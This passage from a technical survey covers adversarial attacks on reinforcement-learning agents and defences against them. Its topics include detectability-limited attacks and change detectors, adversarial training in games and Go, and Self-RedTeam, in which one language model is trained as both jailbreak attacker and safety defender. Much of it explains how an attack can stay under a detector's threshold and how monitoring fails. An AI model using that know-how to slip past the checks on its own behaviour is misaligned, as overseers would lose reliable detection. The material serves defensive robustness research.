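Russo and Proutiere argue that a norm limit on the size of the change does not guarantee that an attack will be at all hard to detect. Whether the victim notices depends on its detection method and on how the environment responds, and a norm limit accounts for neither. They accept that such a limit can be meaningful if the victim has a reference signal for comparison.

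A simple calculation supports the argument by showing that attacks with the same norm can be easy or hard to detect. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by a random amount at each step, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the adversary adds a constant push of 0.1. The information rate is 0.1²/(2σ²) nats per step. With σ = 0.01 this is 50 nats, so one step is usually enough to reveal the attack. With σ = 1 it is 0.005 nats, and detection takes about 2,800 steps at one false alarm per million. If the robot never drifts by chance, any push is immediately visible.

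Russo and Proutiere tested two attacks on a stock-keeping problem, in which a manager orders goods without knowing future demand and the adversary alters the orders. One attack was norm-limited and the other had a capped information rate. At settings where both did similar damage, the second took roughly three times as long to detect. Within each type, more damaging attacks generally had a higher information rate.

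Defenders can also use this method to choose a policy under which damaging attacks are easy to detect. For any given loss, a linear program finds the attack with the lowest information rate that causes at least that loss, and a defender can compare the results for several candidate policies. To keep the problem solvable, however, the program uses an upper bound instead of the true information rate, so the least detectable attack may be harder to catch than the result suggests.

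In this setting, a cap on detectability also limits the damage. The victim sees the true states, so its observations and actions are the true state-action pairs. An attack with an information rate of zero leaves every next-state distribution unchanged, so it cannot lower a return that depends on those pairs. At 0.01 nats per step, the attack changes the next-state distribution by at most 0.07 in total variation on average, though these changes can accumulate over many steps. At the depot, by contrast, the adversary controls the observations and can reduce the reward by two thirds even at an information rate of zero.

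Russo and Proutiere also derive an upper bound on the lost return that depends on the environment but not on the victim's policy. They take this as a sign that a robust policy may not always exist and that detection may be the better defence. The bound alone is weak evidence for that, because some policies could still lose less return than others while staying within it.

### When a cap on detectability binds

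A norm limit or a control probability can describe an adversary's capabilities, while a cap on detectability describes how far it can use them without being caught. Such a cap restricts a real adversary only if the defender knows what normal behaviour looks like, watches the right variables, gathers enough data and can act in time.

#### Knowing what is normal

The calculations above assume that the defender knows the normal distribution exactly. In practice, the defender has to estimate it. At the depot, it takes about 8,900 normal runs to estimate the left gate's share to within one percentage point. The distribution also changes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, notes that agents often run under conditions that differ from those in training.

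If this share drifts by five percentage points with the seasons, tolerating the drift gives the adversary an extra 0.05 of total variation, which lowers the robot's return from 0.33 to 0.28. If the defender instead treats the drift as suspicious, it will cause a false alarm after about 2,500 runs, because a harmless change looks as suspicious as an attack of the same size.

CUSUM also requires the distribution of observations under attack. A defender who doesn't know this distribution will usually take longer to detect the attack than the formula predicts. A real adversary could then exceed the cap for some time without being caught, so a test that enforces the cap would underestimate the damage.

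Current detectors are particularly bad at noticing patterns over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced test environments where disturbances were correlated from one step to the next, and found that leading detectors failed in them. A defender using such a detector therefore can't rely on a cap on attack strength that assumes the best possible detection.

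#### Watching the right variables

Leaving out a variable cannot increase the divergence, and it may remove all the evidence. If the depot robot sees its reward after each run, the attack that keeps the frequencies is easy to detect. The robot always earns 1 in normal play but earns 0 in two runs out of three under this attack, so the first failure usually comes within a run or two. Franzmeyer and colleagues, like Russo and Proutiere, assume that the victim can't use its reward in this way. This assumption is realistic if the robot computes its reward from the sensors that the adversary falsifies, but less so if a customer complains when a parcel doesn't arrive.

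A second sensor, even a fairly poor one, can do the same job if the adversary can't reach it. Suppose an independent sensor at the gates is right 90% of the time, so it normally agrees with the camera in 90% of runs. The attack that keeps the frequencies is invisible in the camera's data, but it lowers this agreement to 37%. The drop provides at least 0.84 nats of evidence per run, enough to raise an alarm after about 16 runs at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

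Whether a defender notices an attack also depends on how they compare the data. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested attacks on an agent in a simulated power system. Some false observations passed a statistical test that compared them with normal ones as a group, but the results suggested a defender could identify them by comparing each with the observations just before it. The paper notes that the original data were known in its tests and that distributions can change for harmless reasons.

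If the defender watches the wrong variables, nobody checks the distribution that the cap applies to, so the adversary can ignore the cap whatever the value of ε.

#### Gathering enough data

If an attack produces 0.01 nats of evidence per step, the defender needs about 1,400 steps to raise an alarm. If a task lasts 200 steps and the defender starts over with each run, the evidence will rarely reach the threshold. Combining evidence across runs solves this only if the same attack continues from run to run.

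Even in a longer run, much of the damage may come before the alarm. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on the detection delay for a run of fixed length. If an attack shifts the mean of a normal distribution, again at 0.01 nats per step, and the defender accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a late one, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps is about 570 steps. The bound is an approximation for long runs, but it suggests that an attack could go undetected for more than half of this run.

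Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence can be misleading when data are limited. In theory, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the chance of missing an attack eventually shrinks roughly like exp(−total divergence). After 1,000 steps at 0.01 nats each, this approximation gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000. For the shifted bell curve with a 1% false-alarm rate, an exact calculation gives 1.6%, about 350 times as high.

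Lorden's formula, in which detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, also assumes that the attack does not depend on the detector's false-alarm setting. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that when it does, the delay can grow in proportion to the time between false alarms. Making false alarms rarer can then delay detection far more than the formula suggests.

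#### Acting in time

Detecting an attack helps the victim only if it can then do something better than carry on, and it may have little time to do so. In the world with a wide and a narrow track, two false images were enough to make the robot fall. The first showed the narrow track, which never appears in normal play, so that image alone proves there was an attack.

Suppose an alarm makes the robot drive at half speed, which is safe on both tracks, whatever it sees. If the alarm takes effect one step after the first false picture, the return is 5.5. If it takes effect two steps after, the robot has already fallen and the return is 1.9, the same as with no detector.

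The fallback also lowers reward. After a false alarm, this robot would earn 5 instead of 10 if it never returned to normal driving. At the depot, ignoring the camera gives 2/3 of the normal reward. If the only fallback is to shut the system down, an adversary can stop the work by setting off the alarm.

Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a victim may have no fallback, but their main comparison counts a detected attack as having done no damage. Detection gives the adversary no reason to hold back if the damage comes before the alarm, if the alarm changes nothing, or if the adversary needs only one success and doesn't mind being discovered afterwards. In these cases, a tester should set the budget by what the adversary can physically reach and change.

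## Training an agent against a limited adversary

If an alarm would come too late to help, a defender can train the victim to withstand attacks. In adversarial training, the victim keeps learning while an adversary learns to attack it. The defender controls how strong the adversary is by setting its budget. The victim learns little from a weak adversary, but a very strong one can make the task impossible.

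### Choosing the budget

The usual goal is the max-min policy, which has the highest worst-case return W(π) against adversaries within the budget. Liu and colleagues cite *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) as an early deep-learning method that trains the agent and adversary together.

The agent's best policy depends on how often the adversary can act. Suppose an adversary controls the vehicle beside the delivery robot with probability ε at each step and crowds the robot whenever it can. With γ = 0.9, the robot's return is 8/(1 + ε) at full speed and 5 at half speed, so full speed is better only when ε is below 0.6.

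| Control probability ε | Return at full speed | Return at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

Full speed and the slower speed are equally good at ε = 0.6. If the robot trains against a weaker adversary, it learns to drive at full speed, as it would have done anyway. It learns to slow down when the adversary is stronger, and then scores 5 points instead of 8 if it is never attacked.

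An adversary can also be too strong to learn from. If an adversary with full control of a vehicle can always knock the robot off the track in the first step, every policy earns the same return, so training can't improve the agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a strong adversary can trap the agent in a poor part of its environment, even if better parts exist.

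### Why two learners can go in circles

Even with a sensible budget, training may not find the max-min policy. For example, it fails in the very small game of matching pennies, where the victim and the adversary each show heads or tails, and the victim wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let u be the victim's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and v the same difference for the adversary. The victim's average result is uv. At the equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, so u = v = 0.

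If both players follow their gradients at the same time with step size η, the updates are

u_new = u + ηv and v_new = v − ηu.

Squaring and adding gives

u_new² + v_new² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²).

The players circle the equilibrium and get further from it with every update, until one of them reaches a pure strategy. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 updates. If the players instead take turns, so that the adversary responds to the victim's new u, they keep circling but the distance stops growing. If each player in turn jumps to its best reply, the victim switches forever between always playing heads and always playing tails.

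The result changes if the adversary still jumps to its best reply but the victim takes small steps. Suppose the victim starts with 62.5% heads, so u = 0.25. The adversary shows only tails, and u falls by 0.1 per update until it reaches −0.05. The adversary then switches to heads, which pushes u back to 0.05. From then on, the adversary can win at most 0.05 per round on average, and smaller steps by the victim would reduce this limit.

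Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors. They tried gradient steps and best responses, with the players updating simultaneously or in turn, and none of the four methods made the victim hard to exploit. A fifth method, in which the victim took small steps and the adversary used best responses, brought the victim's exploitability close to zero.

### An adversary that learns faster

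Their defence applies this difference in speed to larger games. In the first version, the adversary finds its best reply to the current victim, and the victim then takes one small gradient step against it. Finding a best reply at every step takes a lot of computation, so in the second version both players take gradient steps, but the adversary's are much larger. The victim therefore always faces an attack close to the worst one, and cannot gain much by adapting to a temporary weakness in the adversary.

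Liu and colleagues prove that, for any δ > 0 and suitable step sizes, both versions bring the victim's average worst-case return to within δ of V*, the best that any policy can achieve:

(1/T) Σ W(π_t) ≥ V* − δ, summed over t = 1, …, T,

where π_t is the victim's policy after update t. The necessary number of updates T grows polynomially with 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1 − γ). Because the guarantee concerns the average over training, the method returns a randomly chosen policy from the whole run. The last policy, which people usually keep, could be worse, though the team says that an added regularisation term would extend the proof to it.

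The theorem applies to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, not to neural networks. It also assumes a bounded mismatch coefficient, which is roughly the largest ratio between the share of time play spends in a state and the probability that play starts there. For the delivery robot, the ratio is infinite because the robot can end up on the floor but never starts there. The defender could start a tenth of the training runs on the floor, which would bring the coefficient to at most 10.

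For the second version, the proof uses step sizes proportional to δ⁴ for the adversary and δ⁸ for the victim. If we ignore the constants, δ = 0.1 makes the victim's step size about 10⁻⁸, which is too small to train a robot in practice, and the adversary's 10,000 times as large. The theorem is a good reason to let the adversary learn faster than the victim, but it doesn't give a practical ratio of step sizes.

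The experiments support the idea at ordinary speeds. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, searching the whole game tree can find the adversary's exact best reply. Victims trained against these exact replies became the least exploitable, and did so fastest. Gradient training with a large enough difference in speed came close, and did better than training at a single speed.

In RoboSumo, the wrestling game for simulated robots, no exact reply is available. Training at a single speed oscillated, while training at two speeds soon settled. The team then froze the finished victims and trained new attackers against them. At control probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, these attackers did worse against the victims trained at two speeds than against any of those trained at a single speed, by self-play or by fictitious self-play.

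### If the defender guesses the wrong budget

A defender rarely knows how much control a real attacker will have, so Liu and colleagues also tested victims against attack budgets not used in training. The table shows the attacker's score, counting a draw as half a win. Lower scores are better for the victim.

| Control probability in training | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.7 | Attack at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
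| No adversarial training | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For each attack budget, the victim trained at that budget does best, but any adversarial training is better than none. Underestimating the attacker does more harm than overestimating it. A victim trained at 0.3 and attacked at 1.0 concedes 0.21 more than one trained at 1.0, while a victim trained at 1.0 and attacked at 0.3 concedes only 0.06 more than one trained at 0.3. Training at 0.7 is a good compromise because it is never more than 0.03 worse than the best choice.

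This pattern may not hold in other games. The delivery robot loses about as much from either mistake. If it trains against an adversary with full control and meets one with ε = 0.3, it earns 5 instead of 6.2. If it trains at 0.3 and meets full control, it earns 4 instead of 5. The table also omits games without an attack, so it leaves out the main reason to avoid a large training budget.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

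The same attack budget can be too strong in one place and too weak in another. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide almost everything from the agent and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same interference makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is a slightly longer route, the agent should learn to take it, and attacks near the bridge help it do so. If the bridge is the only way across, attacks there must be weak enough that the agent can still cross.

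Their solution is to limit the harm in each state instead of the size of the perturbation. For a given state and action, let Q_normal be the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst the best achievable return under the strongest attack in the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve a return of at least

Q_worst + α (Q_normal − Q_worst).

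With Q_normal = 10, Q_worst = 2 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a return of 6.8. The rule permits every attack in the budget at α = 0 and no loss of return at α = 1.

The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose crossing the bridge earns 10 normally and 0 under the strongest attack, while a detour earns 8 and 4. If the adversary does as much harm as the rule permits, the bridge is worth 10α and the detour 4 + 4α, so the agent should take the detour if α is below 2/3. In a grid world with a large attack budget, an agent using ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, while an agent planning with α = 0.3 still reached the goal.

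In a large task nobody can calculate these returns exactly, so Schott and colleagues estimate them during training:

1. A standard gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation.
2. A learned critic estimates the return that would follow from perturbations of 40 different sizes.
3. The method finds the largest size that still satisfies the α rule.
4. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit, so that the critic keeps learning about the whole range.

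The best possible policy is unknown, so the critic estimates returns for a slowly updated copy of the current agent. The trained attacks therefore preserve what this copy could earn, which only approximates the definition.

The experiments used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with attacks on its observations and three random seeds. Agents trained against one fixed perturbation size resisted that size but did poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Training with randomly drawn sizes gave broader protection. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did better than both the fixed-size and random-size agents at every attack size tested, and also kept a higher return without an attack. These results are promising, but they come from a single task, and the main tests used the same one-step gradient attack as the training. A trained adversary might find weaknesses that this attack misses.

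### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go is a demanding test of adversarial training because the adversary can make any legal move. The attacker is limited mainly by how much computation it can use for training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the adversarial policy that beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones. They also trained new adversaries against each defended program.

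KataGo's developer had already started the first defence in December 2022, by beginning a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions that contained the trap. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but new versions of the ring attack still worked. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating board positions. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the version from that May.

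In the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal strength. KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary, and it continued to beat the earlier ones, but the next adversary then found a variation of the attack that worked.

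The third defence was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might evaluate a group of stones by local patterns and evaluate a large ring incorrectly. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

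The table shows how adversaries trained against each defence performed. A visit is one step of the program's search.

| Defence | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
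| Nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The new adversary that won 81% of games had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, and its training took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. The defended program is well above human level at 512 visits, so these losses are a serious failure. But with eight times as much search, the defended program won almost every game. The project page, *Iterated adversarial training*, reports a similar drop in a second new adversary's win rate, from 91.5% to 5%.

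Nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo much harder to attack with little computation. But the last adversary, trained with 26% of the computation used to train the defended program, still won 42% of games against it when it searched very deeply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, while finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as the defence. They suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually cover the whole family of attacks. People can easily learn to avoid the trap in all its variations, but KataGo seemed to learn each variation separately.

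### What robustness costs in normal play

A Go agent can become robust without getting weaker in normal play, because the ideal player is also impossible to exploit. For the delivery robot, robustness and normal performance conflict, because the best speed against a strong adversary is not the best speed when there is no adversary.

Training can reduce performance even where no such conflict exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) considers false observations that never change which action is best. In theory, one policy is then optimal both with and without an attack, but max-min training on four simulated robots lowered the normal return by 32% to 72%, although it made the robots much harder to attack.

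The table compares ordinary PPO training, max-min training, and the team's method, which uses a softer adversary. "Attacked" is the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Task | Ordinary, normal | Ordinary, attacked | Max-min, normal | Max-min, attacked | Softer, normal | Softer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
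| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small change helps. The strongest adversary heavily penalises fragile policies, which often lie between a mediocre robust policy and a better one. Training then stops at the mediocre policy, because moving towards the better one would first make the results worse. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended up stuck at a poor result.

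One of the Hopper scores fits this explanation. A gradient attack intended to harm the max-min agent raised its average return from 2,101 to 3,156. An agent that does better when an attacker falsifies its observations is probably far from the best policy.

The softer adversary chooses the false observation that most changes the victim's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that most lowers its return. This still discourages fragile behaviour but makes good policies easier to find. The full method also mixes in some ordinary training. Even without that addition, normal return was 75% to 156% higher than with max-min training, which uses the strongest adversary within the budget, and return under attack was higher on all four robot tasks.

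Acting cautiously can also hurt an agent's performance. Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning keeps a list of the true states that could explain what the agent has observed, then chooses the action with the best worst-case value over that list. It uses the same worst-case reasoning in training. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separates the effect of caution in acting from its effect in training by giving the same learned values to a cautious agent and to one that trusts its observations.

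Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule when choosing actions. On a five-by-five grid, it gave a better worst-case result than the trusting rule in 90% of 500 training runs when both rules used the same values. Agents that collected their training data under attack, but otherwise learned and acted in the ordinary way, did about as well as standard Q-learning, so training against an adversary is not enough for this kind of agent if it still treats every observation as accurate.

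The next table compares ordinary agents with agents that use worst-case reasoning throughout. The attacks differ between tasks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Cautious, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Cautious, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | 7.4 | −687 | −612 | −435 |
| Continuous version of the grid | 4.1 | 3.7 | −18 | 1.3 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 500 | 300 | 459 |

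On the small grid, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal that adds 10 points or a bomb that subtracts 10. Without an attack, the cautious agent reached the 1,000-step limit in 70% of its runs. It could not rule out being in any of three or four neighbouring cells, and a move that was safe from one could be dangerous from another. An agent that used the same learned values but trusted its observations typically went straight to the goal, so the values were good enough. An error of one cell is very large on a map this size. On the other two tasks, the allowed error was small compared with the distances that mattered, and caution reduced performance little or not at all.

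The small grid also shows how easily a test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The cautious agent averaged −159 against adversaries that could not see its list of possible states, and −435 against adversaries that could. Both scores are better than its −687 without an attack. An adversary can always report the true state, which amounts to not attacking, so the strongest attack would hold the agent to −687 or worse. Neither group of adversaries had found that attack.

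### Language models that attack and defend

Researchers use the same kind of game to make language models safer. An attacker writes prompts intended to produce harmful answers, and a defender learns to respond safely. A defender trained only on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to recognise little else, just as the simulated runner overcame one adversary and then lost to the next.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. Automatic classifiers then judge the exchange. The defender is rewarded for giving safe answers, refusing harmful requests and answering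 harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Because refusing a harmless request rewards the attacker, the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything.

The team proves that the defender answers every prompt safely at an equilibrium of a simplified version of this game. They assume that refusing always earns zero and that unsafe answers earn less. The defender can guarantee zero by always refusing, so it cannot earn less than zero at equilibrium. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and the defender would earn less than zero, which is a contradiction.

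"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the proof doesn't cover that model's mistakes. It also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Self-RedTeam updates both roles together, and such updates can cycle, as they can in matching pennies. Actual training also adds other rewards, such as one for preserving the intent of the original request.

A KL penalty restrains both roles. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the training subtracts

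β log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

where π is the current model, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Summed over a whole text and averaged over the texts that the attacker writes, this is β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The attacker therefore pays for writing prompts that the reference model would rarely produce. The penalty resembles the price that Nakanishi and colleagues put on unlikely sensor noise. A real attacker pays no such price, so the defender may get little practice against very unnatural prompts.

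The five trained models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, nevertheless did well on 14 outside safety benchmarks. For models that had already had standard safety training, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. An attacker trained against a fixed defender tended to settle on a few themes, while training both roles together produced attacks 17.8% more varied in meaning.

Other papers set up the game differently. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate attacker and defender models and freezes each while the other learns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains two models but does not treat the game as zero-sum, because the attacker's and defender's goals are not exact opposites. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker alone on progressively harder tasks before joint training begins, so that the defender does not overpower it early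 on.
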